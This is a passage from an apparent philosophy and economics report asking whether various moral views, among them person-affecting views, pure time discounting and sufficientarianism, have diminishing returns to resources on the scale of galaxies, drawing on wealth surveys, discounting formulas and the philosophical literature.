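Another way to find out whether people are satiable is to ask them. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and say how much money they would want in it. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life*, explains that the researchers worried people would think about the long hours, risks or crimes that might be needed to get rich, so they presented the amounts as prizes in hypothetical lotteries with equal odds. Each prize was ten times the previous one, from $10,000 up to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

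In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. The share choosing the top prize ranged from 8% to 39% and was highest in Indonesia. People who chose it tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. They were also more likely to say they would use the money to help others, although they ranked helping others no higher among their values than other people did.

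Ten million dollars is a ten-thousandth of the top prize, the same fraction that humans receive in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise with digital minds. If the answers are accurate, most people would be satisfied with a very small share of the top prize.

The answers are also surprising because the larger prizes cost nothing extra. On any curve from the constant-elasticity formula, $100 billion is better than $10 million, so someone with η = 1.26 should choose the top prize. People who refused it may think that great wealth brings trouble, or that more money would do nothing for them. Many may have answered how much they need rather than how much they would take. Because the prizes stopped at $100 billion, the study can't distinguish people with unlimited wants from people who want a great deal.

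In *Is modern economics built on a lie*, Bain says that economists also based criticisms on the work of a fellow economist, Richard Easterlin. Easterlin used American surveys that asked about ten goods, such as a second car and a vacation home, and concluded that as people got richer, they still wanted about two more of these goods than they had. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalysed the full data from 11,865 people and found that about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

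Reviewers objected that a list of ten goods leaves out most of what people might want. Bain replied that economists had accepted the same list as evidence for insatiable wants, and that when asked broader questions, only about half of respondents wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. Accepting the list only as evidence for insatiable wants is a double standard, but the objection is still correct because someone who has all ten goods may want an eleventh. One journal editor rejected the paper partly because very few economists believe that people literally can never have enough. Bain takes this as evidence that textbooks mislead students, but it also means that the study refutes a claim most of its critics don't hold.

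### From large incomes to cosmic ones

The surveys cover a tiny part of the range of wealth that matters for dividing galaxies. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers a future in which the people who decide how society develops are millions or even billions of times richer than we are. In the phone data, the highest incomes are about 30 times the lowest, and the comparison with the very rich extends that range by a few more factors of ten.

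Better surveys may not help much. If we draw a logarithm and a curve with η = 1.26 through the median happiness scores at $15,000 and $250,000, the two curves are never more than half a point apart on a 100-point scale between those incomes. For a billionfold rise in consumption, however, the same formulas give gains of 20.7 and 3.83, respectively. A small error in how people use the scale could therefore reverse the conclusion about a ceiling. η might also change with wealth, since the formula assumes it is constant mainly for convenience.

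The benefits of money could level off for reasons that a curve fitted to incomes would miss. In Killingsworth's study, people's sense of control over their lives statistically accounted for 74% of the link between income and happiness. A person who already controls nearly everything about their own life has little more control to gain. New technology could have the opposite effect by letting the rich buy things that no one can buy today.

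A much longer life is the most important example. The formula describes consumption in a given year, and the surveys compare people with roughly the same lifespan. Suppose a year at today's level of consumption is worth 1 unit more than not living that year. With logarithmic utility, consuming a thousand times as much in that year would raise its value to 7.9. If the same resources could instead provide a thousand years at today's level, those years would be worth 1,000. Doubling the resources would then double both the number of years and their total value, whatever η is. Returns would diminish again if people got bored or cared less about their distant future selves, but there is no evidence from lives that long. Forethought also notes that other wants for oneself can be linear, such as wanting more copies of oneself or more galaxies.

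Some goods matter to people because others have less of them. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2009), in *Does Relative Income Matter*, found that in the United States, Germany and some other rich countries, people get less happiness from their own income when others earn more. Surveys that compare rich and poor at one time would therefore overstate what people gain when everyone gets richer. Still, *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a 2026 study of 33 European countries, found that both life satisfaction and emotional wellbeing rise with a country's GDP over time, although it does not claim that growth causes the rise.

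Sharing resources can't always satisfy a wish for rank. If someone mainly wants to own more than a rival, the value of their resources to them jumps when they overtake the rival, however much the rival owns. Two rivals who both want this can't both get it, even if each has ten billion galaxies.

The surveys also provide almost no evidence about what people want for others. Someone who needs only $10 million for their ideal life may want the same for everyone alive. For eight billion people, that comes to $80,000 trillion, which is enormous today but still limited. The sum has no such limit if they also want more happy people to exist.

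## Views that favour existing people or earlier times

Someone can want everyone to live well without wanting more people to exist. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, quote a 1973 slogan from the philosopher Jan Narveson, who favoured "making people happy" but was "neutral about making happy people". If he is right, an impartial person may have no use for most galaxies, because nobody will be there to benefit from them. Giving benefits less weight the later they come also limits demand for resources. Most galaxies are millions or billions of light years away, so even a slight discount for delay can make them almost worthless.

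### Whose wellbeing counts

On person-affecting views, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. Human extinction would therefore be bad because of what it does to the people who die. The happy lives that never begin would be no loss, because there is nobody who is deprived of them.

Holders of these views disagree about who counts. On the narrowest version, only people alive now count. A wider version adds future people who will exist whatever we choose. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, uses a looser formulation, on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist.

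All of these versions draw on the neutrality intuition, the idea that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. Most people don't extend this idea to miserable lives, which they think are bad to create. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) point out in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that someone who accepts this asymmetry might even judge extinction to be good.

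The economist Partha Dasgupta supports a weaker idea with a case he calls Replacement. We can save a dying person, who will have 50 more happy years, or let them die and create someone else who will have 50 equally happy years. The total view ranks the two options equally, but many people feel a stronger reason to save the person who already exists. However, this shows only that new lives count for less, and any fixed positive weight on them still leads to a linear view. Suppose a new happy life has a millionth of the weight of an existing one. The 10³⁶ lives that could fill the Milky Way would still count for as much as 10³⁰ existing people, and twice as many galaxies would count for twice as much.

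Full neutrality has a logical problem. Suppose creating Ann with wellbeing 5 is exactly as good as not creating her, and so is creating her with wellbeing 10. The two ways of creating her must then be equally good, but she is better off in the second and nobody is worse off. Defenders can reply that creating Ann and not creating her aren't comparable, so neither is better and they aren't equally good. This reply gives up completeness, one of the four conditions for measuring value by gambles. John Broome, the philosopher who named the intuition, also objected that this kind of neutrality can cancel out harms to other people. If we create Ann and slightly harm someone else, the combined result may also not be comparable with doing nothing, so the harm doesn't count against the choice as it should.

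### A fixed number of people

If only a fixed group of N people counts, the best use of R units of resources is usually to share them equally. Total value is then V(R) = N × u(R/N), where u is the wellbeing that one person gets from their share. The total therefore flattens if u does. But if each unit always adds k to someone's wellbeing, then V(R) = N × k × R/N = kR. The number of people cancels out, so a view that counts only 8 billion people has linear returns to resources, as total utilitarianism does.

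Eight billion people sharing 20 billion galaxies would have 2.5 galaxies each, or more than a trillion stars if there are 10²² in all. Suppose a person with s stars has utility s/(s + 1), which is a very generous estimate of how much one person could use. Each person would get halfway to the upper limit of 1 with one star and 99% of the way with 99 stars. Giving everyone 99 stars would take fewer than two average galaxies. On these assumptions, the view is extremely satiable.

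Value can rise linearly with resources because resources can lengthen people's lives as well as improve them. Bostrom adds that advanced technology could greatly expand people's mental capacities, and he sees no clear reason why further gains in lifespan or mental capacity must be worth much less.

The value of extra years depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time. A common argument for caring less about one's distant future is that memories and character change, so less of oneself will be around to experience it. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, argues that the standard version of this argument justifies only a form of discounting that others could exploit. Someone who still accepts the argument will value their billionth year less than their hundredth. The same question of identity applies to copies. Someone's wellbeing can grow with the number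 of their copies if each copy is still them, but if the copies are new people, a strict person-affecting view gives their happiness no weight, so filling galaxies with them would add no value.

### Speed against safety

Unless their lives become much longer, people alive today have almost no use for distant space. Within a century, even ships travelling at the speed of light would reach only a tiny part of the galaxy. In that case, Bostrom says, a person-affecting utilitarian would count the loss from extinction as an average of perhaps 40 years of life for each of the six billion people alive when he was writing. He puts that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would be very important, but it would not take priority over everything else.

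The conclusion changes if some people now alive might survive to use the resources. Bostrom thinks forecasts of technology are too unreliable for anyone to put the chance below about 1%. If wellbeing rises in proportion to resources, a 1% chance of an astronomical gain is still an astronomical expected gain. The person-affecting utilitarian then wants humanity to expand into space while people now alive are still living.

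Total utilitarians have little reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, and Bostrom estimates that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By that estimate, a total utilitarian should accept at most a ten-millionth of a percentage point of extra risk to avoid a one-year delay. Suppose that only people who are alive when life extension arrives will benefit from it. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, so about 64 million people would miss out for each year of delay. If the gain is so large that ordinary lifespans hardly matter by comparison, a person-affecting utilitarian should accept up to about 0.8 percentage points of extra extinction risk to get life extension a year earlier, roughly eight million times what the total utilitarian would accept.

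### The non-identity problem

The best-known objection to person-affecting views starts from how easily our choices affect who is born. If a couple conceives a month later, they will have a different child. A large policy alters where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so within a few centuries everyone alive may be someone who would not have existed without it.

Suppose we choose to use up natural resources. People living in 300 years are much poorer as a result, though their lives are still worth living. They can't complain that we made them worse off, because they would never have existed if we had conserved the resources. The policy seems worse for nobody, yet most people think something is wrong with it. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

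This problem is especially damaging for the version that counts future people who will exist anyway, because after a few generations there are hardly any such people. Bostrom himself says that, on a person-affecting view, our current actions will typically not affect the wellbeing of any future people except those who develop from existing embryos and fetuses. In practice, the wider version therefore reduces to the narrow one.

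Some people accept this result. Beard and Kaczmarek consider it the most plausible defence of ignoring future people. On this view, future people matter, but we can do nothing to help them. *Staking our future* (Mogensen, 2019) gives a different reply, arguing that it might be better, though not obligatory, for parents to wait and conceive a child who would have a better life. This explains why parents who don't wait may have done nothing wrong. But if waiting is better without being better for anyone, the person-affecting account of value is false.

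A third option is to care how well future people live, whoever they are, but not how many of them there are. This fits what many people believe about conserving resources. It also lets Greaves and colleagues argue that someone with a person-affecting view should still care about the distant future, because decisions about climate change or AI could make life better or worse for a very long time. Their argument fails on the narrow view, because those decisions will also determine who is born. For a given population, returns to resources under the third option level off or stay linear to the same degree as each person's wellbeing does.

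### Caring less about later benefits

Economists compare present and future consumption with a formula from the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on goods, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1.26, then ηg is about 2.5%, so an extra dollar next year is worth about 2.5% less than a dollar today because people will be richer. The remaining term, δ (delta), is pure time preference. It gives later wellbeing itself less weight, even if the person who benefits is no richer.

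In a debate over climate policy, the economist William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% a year and Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1%. Wellbeing 200 years from now has about 5% of the weight of present wellbeing at Nordhaus's rate and 82% at Stern's. Stern's figure represents the chance each year that humanity will die out, so it isn't strictly a time preference, but a constant risk of extinction lowers expected value along the same curve.

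Suppose a civilisation starts expanding today, in every direction and at a constant speed, through evenly spread stars. After t years it occupies a sphere whose radius is proportional to t, so it has ct³ stars for some constant c. Let each star produce one unit of value a year, and let the weight of a unit at time t be e^(−δt). The total discounted value is:

∫₀^∞ ct³e^(−δt) dt = 6c/δ⁴

Integrating by parts three times turns t³ into 3t², then 6t, then 6, dividing by δ each time, and the last integral divides by δ a fourth time. The total is finite because exponential decline eventually outpaces any power of t. If x = δT, the share of the total that arrives by year T is 1 − e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6). This share reaches half when x is about 3.67 and 99% when x is about 10.05.

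| δ per year | Half of all value arrives within | 99% arrives within | Ceiling compared with δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,672 years | 10,045 years | 10,000 times |
| 0.5% | 734 years | 2,009 years | 16 times |
| 1% | 367 years | 1,005 years | 1 |
| 1.5% | 245 years | 670 years | 0.2 times |

A total utilitarian who discounts the future at 1% a year becomes satiable. There is about one star per 250 cubic light years near the Sun, so a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would reach fewer than 20 million stars in 1,005 years, out of perhaps 10²². If it stopped expanding after 500 years and kept the stars it had, it would still get about 88% of the achievable value.

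Discounting at the same rate still favours expansion over staying at home. One star that produces value forever is worth 1/δ, or 100 units. Expansion is worth about 10 million units at the speed of light and about 10,000 at a tenth of that speed, which is still a hundred times as much as the home star. All the other stars together would add less than the Sun only if the slower ships also left 500 years late.

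The ceiling also has little practical effect if δ is small enough. If δ is a billionth of a percent a year, wellbeing in 10 billion years keeps 90% of its weight, and returns within the affectable universe are almost the same as without discounting.

### Hyperbolic discounting

Psychologists often describe people's impatience with a hyperbolic curve, such as 1/(1 + kt), rather than an exponential one. The two can look alike over short periods. If k and the exponential rate δ are both 1% a year, the weights after ten years are 0.91 and 0.90. But after 1,000 years, the hyperbolic weight is 1/11 and the exponential weight is about 1/22,000.

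Under hyperbolic discounting, the value produced each year is ct³/(1 + kt), which is close to (c/k)t² for large t. The total up to year T is then roughly cT³/(3k), which grows without limit, and about seven-eighths of it comes in the second half of that period. Someone who discounts this way may therefore care intensely about next week and still want as many galaxies as possible. More generally, if weight falls as a power of time, the total is finite only if the weight falls faster than 1/t⁴.

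Hyperbolic discounting leads to changes of mind. Someone might prefer saving two lives in 101 years to saving one in 100 years, then reverse that preference when the first date is near. Economists often treat these reversals as irrational, so they assume a constant discount rate. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* argues that anyone who considers it rational to favour the near future should also allow this inconsistent kind of preference. If so, inconsistency is not a reason to rule out the versions of impatience that have no ceiling.

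### The case against discounting

Ramsey put δ in his formula, but in 1928 he called such discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. His private opinion may have differed. Beard and Kaczmarek quote another passage in which he says that the world will eventually cool and everything will die, but that the present value of this "at compound discount is almost nothing".

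The basic objection is the same appeal to impartiality that supports linear views. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, gives the example of curing a headache, whose value shouldn't depend on the year if the person, their circumstances and what they deserve are the same. She lists Ramsey and the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick among the many writers who treated this kind of impartiality as axiomatic. Greaves and colleagues imagine a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years. They think we clearly should save the two. At δ = 1%, the extra 90 years reduce each later victim's relative weight to 0.41, so saving both counts for only 0.81 times as much as saving the one.

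Another argument against discounting uses the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose that Sarah could live in this century or the next, that her life would go slightly better in the next, and that the choice affects nobody else. The later life is better under the Pareto principle, but a positive δ can rank the earlier one higher, so a supporter of discounting must sometimes prefer an outcome that is worse for the only person it affects.

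Discounting also raises a problem about the past. If the weight given to events keeps rising at the same rate as we go back in time, a death in ancient Rome was far worse than a death today. If the rate applies only to the future, our judgements will shift as time passes. Greaves imagines Ben, who discounts his future enjoyment by 60% a day but gives the past full weight. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday, because the two are worth only 0.8 times as much to him as the one. By Wednesday he regrets this, as he could have predicted. Greaves notes that this is milder than the inconsistency that makes people abandon their plans, since Ben never tries to reverse his decision while he still can.

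### The case from special obligations

Many people think it is acceptable to care more about their own children than about strangers, but don't believe that strangers matter less in themselves. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, Mogensen applies this idea to generations: we have strong reasons to favour our children, weaker ones to favour our grandchildren, and so on as kinship becomes more distant. Discounting for time would then be a rough way of discounting for kinship.

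Parfit accepted some discounting of this kind but thought it could not justify the standard practice. He held that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harms. Mogensen disagrees, arguing that most people would think it much worse to divert a runaway trolley onto their own child than onto a stranger. Parfit also pointed out that kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone, so our descendants should never count for less than strangers do now. Mogensen accepts this. On this view, a rate of 1.5% a year for 500 years would be justified only if one of us counted for as much as 1,710 living strangers, which he thinks would require excessive clan loyalty. The rate must therefore fall towards zero.

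Kinship also seems irrelevant to a rich country choosing between helping poor foreigners today and protecting their descendants from climate change, since neither group is its kin. Mogensen replies that humanity as a whole can have reasons that no individual has. Suppose Hiroko and Nadezhda can together rescue two of three drowning people: Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger. Neither woman has a special reason to save the other's child, but together they have most reason to save both children. Similarly, the next generation are the children of everyone now alive, taken together.

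*Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) defends the stronger claim that closeness in time always matters in itself. In one example, someone in a bunker can stop only one of two missiles. The first will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the second will kill 6,000 people in 70 years. Many of the people Lloyd has asked would stop the first, a preference that requires a discount of only about 0.26% a year. Lloyd explains this by arguing that people can have duties only about events they could still influence. People who live at nearly the same time share most of those events, and he thinks this shared burden can give rise to a special obligation, as friendship does.

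Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that possible burdens can do this. Members of the present generation would all owe reparations if they had owned slaves, but it would be absurd for that shared possibility to strengthen their duties to one another. Beard and Kaczmarek instead offer an argument based on an analogy. Suppose miners are trapped in two shafts, A and B, and a tunnel lets rescuers pass from A to B but not back. Miners in B can get help from either shaft, while miners in A can get it only from A. If everyone gave both groups equal concern, the miners in A would receive less care, so rescuers in A should favour them. People alive now are like the miners in A, since nobody in the future can come back to help them. The argument is weaker if we know that the people in B will not help one another, a difficulty that Beard and Kaczmarek leave open.

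The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a more practical argument. He calculated that, on plausible assumptions, a zero rate would require the present generation to save more than two-thirds of its income for later ones. Greaves finds this objection more compelling than the similar complaint that utilitarianism asks the rich to give too much to the poor, because here the sacrifice would benefit people who are already richer. She also notes that some economists keep δ at zero and avoid this result by assuming that extra consumption loses value faster as consumption rises. One can also accept that future wellbeing matters just as much but deny that we must always produce the best outcome.

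None of these arguments establishes the constant rate that the ceiling requires. Lloyd rejects it because, at 1% a year, saving one person today would be better than saving a billion people about 2,070 years from now, which he finds extremely implausible. He concludes that the weight on later lives must level off above zero, because we have some duty to save anyone, whenever they live. He suggests that this floor might be below 1/500. By one of the lower cost estimates he considers, the money that saves one life from malaria could instead add 500 future lives in expectation by reducing the risk of extinction, so a floor that low would favour spending on malaria. It would not produce a ceiling, however, because a value that doubles with the number of galaxies still doubles after it is divided by 500.

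### The rates people choose

The evidence on whether ordinary people value earlier lives more is mixed. Lloyd reviews a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick in which 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution next year and one 100 years from now were equally bad. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save 100 years from now to be as good as saving 100 this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. The question may have led respondents to think that future lives should count for less, and they may have doubted that a programme would save anyone a century later.

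Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed over 200 experts on discounting. More than three-quarters found a 2% discount rate on goods acceptable, although recommendations ranged from 0 to 10%. The experts agreed less about pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%, according to Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* later extended the comparison to philosophers.

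The reasons behind a discount rate may not matter much for climate policy if the recommendations are similar, but they matter a great deal for dividing galaxies. An expert who chooses a constant rate of 0.5% gets 99% of all value within about 2,009 years, while one who chooses zero may want the whole affectable universe. Averaging their rates would be a mistake. If someone thinks 0 and 1% are equally likely to be the right rate and averages the resulting weights instead, the average weight falls towards one half but never below it, so value has no ceiling. Even a 1% chance that the rate should be zero would leave the distant future with at least 1% of its full weight. The ceiling therefore requires certainty that the rate is positive and constant, or a decision to act as if it were.

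### Trading with an impatient party

People who discount at a constant rate are easy to bargain with about distant resources. At 1% a year, a star that becomes available in 1,000 years is worth about 1/22,000 of the same star today. The delay hardly matters to someone who doesn't discount and expects the star to last a billion years. Both would gain from trading one star now for anywhere between two and 22,000 stars in 1,000 years, so they have good reason to divide space, with the discounter taking the nearer regions. Ramsey noticed that if such trades are repeated, people who discount more than their neighbours could borrow until they are reduced to subsistence while patient people accumulate wealth, which would give patient values an advantage over time.

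At a discount rate of 1% a year, delaying the whole expansion by one year loses about 1% of its value, as much as a 1% chance of losing everything. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that discounting barely weakens the reasons to prevent extinction, since extinction removes the entire future, including the part that still counts after discounting. That is right when the alternative is to do nothing for future people. But an impatient party will also accept far more risk than a patient one in order to start earlier. Its position resembles that of a person-affecting utilitarian who hopes to live long enough to benefit.

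Two impatient parties can't settle their conflict by trading near stars for distant ones, because both want the near ones. If they are both total utilitarians with different ideas of happiness, each also values the stars available in a given year in proportion to how many it controls. Dividing 20 billion galaxies would then help them very little, since almost everything they compete for lies within about a thousand light years of Earth.

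## Sufficiency views

Someone who cares equally about all times and places may still think that no one needs very much. Sufficiency views, also called sufficientarianism, hold that what matters most is that everyone has enough. In the best-known statement of the view, *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that inequality is "of no moral consequence" as long as nobody has too little. For Frankfurt, people have enough money when they are content with what they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be. They may still be unhappy, but they can't reasonably blame a lack of money.

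Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, bases the threshold on the compassion of an imaginary impartial spectator. On his view, worse-off people get absolute priority, but only while they are badly off. His threshold is high. Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, cites Crisp's figure of 80 years of high-quality life, which Crisp also applies to animals.

Crisp's main example, which he returned to in a reply to the philosopher Larry Temkin (Crisp 2003), is set in Beverly Hills. Ten rich people have wellbeing 80, and 10,000 super-rich people have wellbeing 90. We can give fine wine to one group, raising each member's wellbeing by 2. Crisp thinks we should choose the 10,000, since it seems absurd to give the merely rich priority for being slightly worse off. But the example relies heavily on the difference in group size. The super-rich would gain 20,000 units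 and the rich only 20, so a prioritarian would disagree with Crisp only if gains at 80 mattered over a thousand times as much as gains at 90. If each group had ten people, prioritarians would have to favour the rich, while Crisp would have no preference.

### Two theses

In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), Paula Casal divided the sufficiency doctrine into two claims. The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to live above some threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that some other distributive principles, such as equality and priority to the worse off, don't apply once everyone is above it. Casal concluded that sufficiency can supplement those principles but can't replace them, according to Farrelly's summary in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007).

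Even together, the two theses don't make a view satiable. Someone can think that inequality above the line is irrelevant and still think that more wellbeing there is better. Crisp relies on this in his Beverly Hills case, where both groups already have enough and he picks the larger total gain. The curve goes flat at the line only if benefits above it have no moral value.

Later versions often drop the negative thesis. *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields 2012) argues that we have weighty reasons to secure enough for people, and that our reasons to benefit them further are of a different kind. *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer 2021) requires only that a sufficiency view give benefits below some threshold priority over benefits above it, and that this priority not be just a means to something else. The priority can be absolute, or large enough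 benefits above the threshold can outweigh it.

### Ten units for two people

Suppose two people share ten units of wellbeing, and six units are enough for one person.

| Split | People with enough | Total shortfall | Total of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 and 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 and 0 | 1 | 6 | 36 |

Economists usually read Frankfurt as proposing to maximise the number of people with enough. Splitting ten units equally between two people may lift neither to the line, while a split of six and four lifts one, so this headcount version favours concentrating resources when there isn't enough for everyone. It also ranks leaving the other person with four and leaving them with nothing as equally good. *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* (Benbaji 2005) defends sufficiency but rejects this version. If two people will stay below the line whatever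 we do, a headcount implies that it doesn't matter whether one of them dies painfully at the age of ten.

Adding up shortfalls avoids that result, but it ranks the first two splits equally. Squaring each shortfall before adding gives large shortfalls more weight, so the equal split ranks highest.

*Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2021) defines a family of views that connects these versions. In the example, we can add to the squared shortfalls a fixed penalty k for each person below the line. The equal split then scores 2 + 2k and the six-four split scores 4 + k, where lower is better. The six-four split is better if k is greater than 2, and as k grows without limit the ranking approaches a headcount. Bossert and colleagues show that one further principle rules out the penalty. Under this principle, a transfer to a worse-off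 person below the line is an improvement even if the giver drops below the line too, provided the giver doesn't end up with less than the recipient.

For one person, value measured by a headcount jumps at six, as it does for an indivisible good such as a sacred place. If value is measured by unweighted shortfalls, it rises in a straight line until six and then stops. If the shortfalls are squared, it rises more and more slowly as it approaches six, where it levels off. On versions like Shields's, value can keep rising past the threshold at a different rate.

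The curves look different for a large population. If everyone starts with nothing and wellbeing is proportional to resources, a headcount rises by one person for every six units. With eight billion people, those steps are so small that the curve is practically a straight line until everyone has enough. Unweighted shortfalls give the same line, so the two versions have almost identical returns to resources, although the resources could be distributed very differently under each. With squared shortfalls, half of the resources needed to give everyone enough provide 75% of the value.

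Discounting gains above the sufficiency line has much weaker effects than ignoring them. If enough for everyone takes one star, and each further star adds a hundredth as much value as the first, then with 10²² stars the first provides only about one part in 10²⁰ of the achievable value. The view would be satiable only if value above the line also levelled off, as it might for a fixed group of people with limited uses for wealth.

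### Absolute priority and new people

Bossert and colleagues give people below the line absolute priority by ranking outcomes in two stages. Let u be a person's lifetime wellbeing, θ (theta) the threshold, and g a function that rises with wellbeing but flattens, as in prioritarianism. Without the extra penalty, the rule is:

1. Add up g(u) − g(θ) for everyone below θ. The outcome with the higher total is better.
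2. If those totals are equal, add up g(u) − g(α) for everyone at or above θ. The outcome with the higher total is better.

Here α is the critical level for adding people. *Critical-level Sufficientarianism* (Kamaga, Cato and Bossert, 2021) examines the case where α equals θ.

No single curve can represent this ranking. Compare an outcome where everyone has 6, which is just enough, with a gamble that will probably give everyone 100 but might leave one person at 5. If absolute priority extends to risks, any chance of leaving that person at 5 makes the gamble worse. This violates continuity, one of the four conditions for measuring value by gambles.

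The critical level can't be below the threshold. Suppose the threshold θ is 6, the critical level α is 4, and everyone in some world is below 6. Creating Ben at 5 would improve that world, and because the improvement is below the threshold, it takes priority over anything above it. The world with Ben at 5 would therefore be better than the same world with Ben at 7, where he no longer counts among the people below the threshold. But Ben is better off at 7 and nobody is worse off, so the ranking must be wrong.

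Creating someone below the line is thus always a loss, and no number of flourishing people can make up for it. If 10³⁶ people lived in the Milky Way and one in a billion fell short, 10²⁷ people would be below the line, and settling the galaxy would be worse than leaving it empty. But if a civilisation could guarantee everyone enough, only the second stage would matter. Its total grows without limit as people above the critical level are added, so returns to resources would be linear. On this view, a civilisation should therefore either avoid expanding or settle every galaxy, depending on how reliably it can prevent deprivation.

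Bossert and colleagues also find that some of these rankings avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the sadistic conclusion, which is the main drawback of critical-level views. The sadistic conclusion is that adding miserable people can be better than adding happy ones. A threshold of 6 with unweighted shortfalls leads to it, because adding eight people at 5 creates a total shortfall of 8, while adding one person at −1 creates a shortfall of 7. Avoiding both problems requires a threshold of zero, where life is only just worth living, and a critical level above zero. With a threshold that low, "enough" means much less than it did for Frankfurt or Crisp.

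### How much of the universe is enough

If "enough" means 80 good years, the energy of one star could probably provide it for everyone alive. But if each person needed three galaxies, the 20 billion galaxies within reach would be too few, and a view that maximises the number of people with enough would favour giving three each to about 6.7 billion people and nothing to the rest. Hardly anyone sets the threshold that high. In surveys about their ideal life, most people were satisfied with ten million dollars, which is tiny by comparison.

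The line can also depend on what other people have. If it is 60% of the median income, doubling every income doubles the line too, and nobody crosses it. Within one society, an equal distribution would put everyone above this line at any level of wealth, so meeting it depends on distribution rather than growth.

A relative threshold can be very demanding when it compares groups. Suppose two equally large groups divide the affectable universe, and members of the first have enough only if they each have at least half as much as members of the second. The first group needs a third of everything, however much there is. If a tenth as much were enough, it would still need about 9%. In *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, Cholewa proposes two thresholds, one fixed and objective and the other based on relative fairness. In a very rich future, only the second would be hard to meet.

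The returns to resources on a sufficiency view depend most on whether creating more people with enough counts as a gain. For a fixed population and a modest fixed line, a sufficiency view with no further aims above the line is satiable. But Page (2007), in *Justice Between Generations*, applies a headcount across generations, and Casal describes him as wanting to maximise the number of people above the line. On that view, if one star can support a hundred billion people with enough, two stars can support two hundred billion, and returns stay linear however many galaxies are available.

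Aiming only to minimise the number of people below the line has the opposite problem, because human extinction would reduce that number to zero. Casal's solution is a duty to leave enough for "enough others", a population large enough to last and to continue what is valuable about humanity. This adds a second threshold, for the number of people, and the view remains satiable. She finds a precedent in John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1848 that population should be large enough rather than as large as possible. Mill thought Britain's population, then almost 28 million, was already ample for cooperation and social life.

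### Is the line arbitrary?

Many critics doubt that any point on a scale of wellbeing could matter so much. If 6 is enough, 5.99 is almost enough, yet a headcount treats 6 as a success and 5.99 as a failure. Cato and Chung, in *Welfarism and Continuity in Ethical Theory*, suggest that continuity expresses Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike. The objection is strongest against headcounts and absolute priority. If shortfalls are squared, someone at 5.99 adds only 0.0001 to the total, so a small error in placing the line hardly matters.

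Casal replies that some needs have a natural end. Once a starving stranger has had enough food, more food can't nourish them further. This reply works well for hunger and shelter, but she acknowledges that thresholds look arbitrary on a continuous scale of welfare or resources. Thresholds are therefore easiest to defend for specific needs, which also take few resources to meet.

Timmer points out that many other theories face a similar charge. John Rawls, for example, gave basic liberties absolute priority over fairness in the distribution of resources. That doesn't justify any particular threshold, but rejecting all such priorities would rule out far more than sufficientarianism.

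### Large benefits above the line

Suppose everyone has enough, and a new treatment could give a billion people 20 more healthy years without making anyone worse off. If gains above the sufficiency line have no value, the treatment would be worth nothing. It is hard to believe that anyone would be indifferent to it. A sufficientarian can reply that the line should be higher, but the same question arises at the new line.

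Frankfurt's own argument is mainly about inequality. According to *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism*, he accepted that inequality can damage goods such as democracy, but attributed the harm to some people having too little in absolute terms. Even if he is right, it follows only that inequality among people above the sufficiency line is harmless, and the treatment's value doesn't depend on inequality.

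Shields can accept that the treatment is valuable, since on his account people above the line still have claims of a different kind. *Why not More Equality?* credits him with distinguishing indifference to the remaining inequalities from agnosticism about them. But *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift* (Nielsen 2017) objects that Shields says too little about how to weigh the different reasons and doesn't adequately explain why they change at the line. Without those weights, we can't tell how much someone with this view would give up in a bargain over galaxies.

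Someone who has enough might also object to others having far more. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* notes that Casal's wording of the negative thesis rejects egalitarian and prioritarian reasoning but doesn't mention upper limits on wealth. A person could therefore need only a planet and still oppose a deal that gives someone else a galaxy.

### Small benefits below the line

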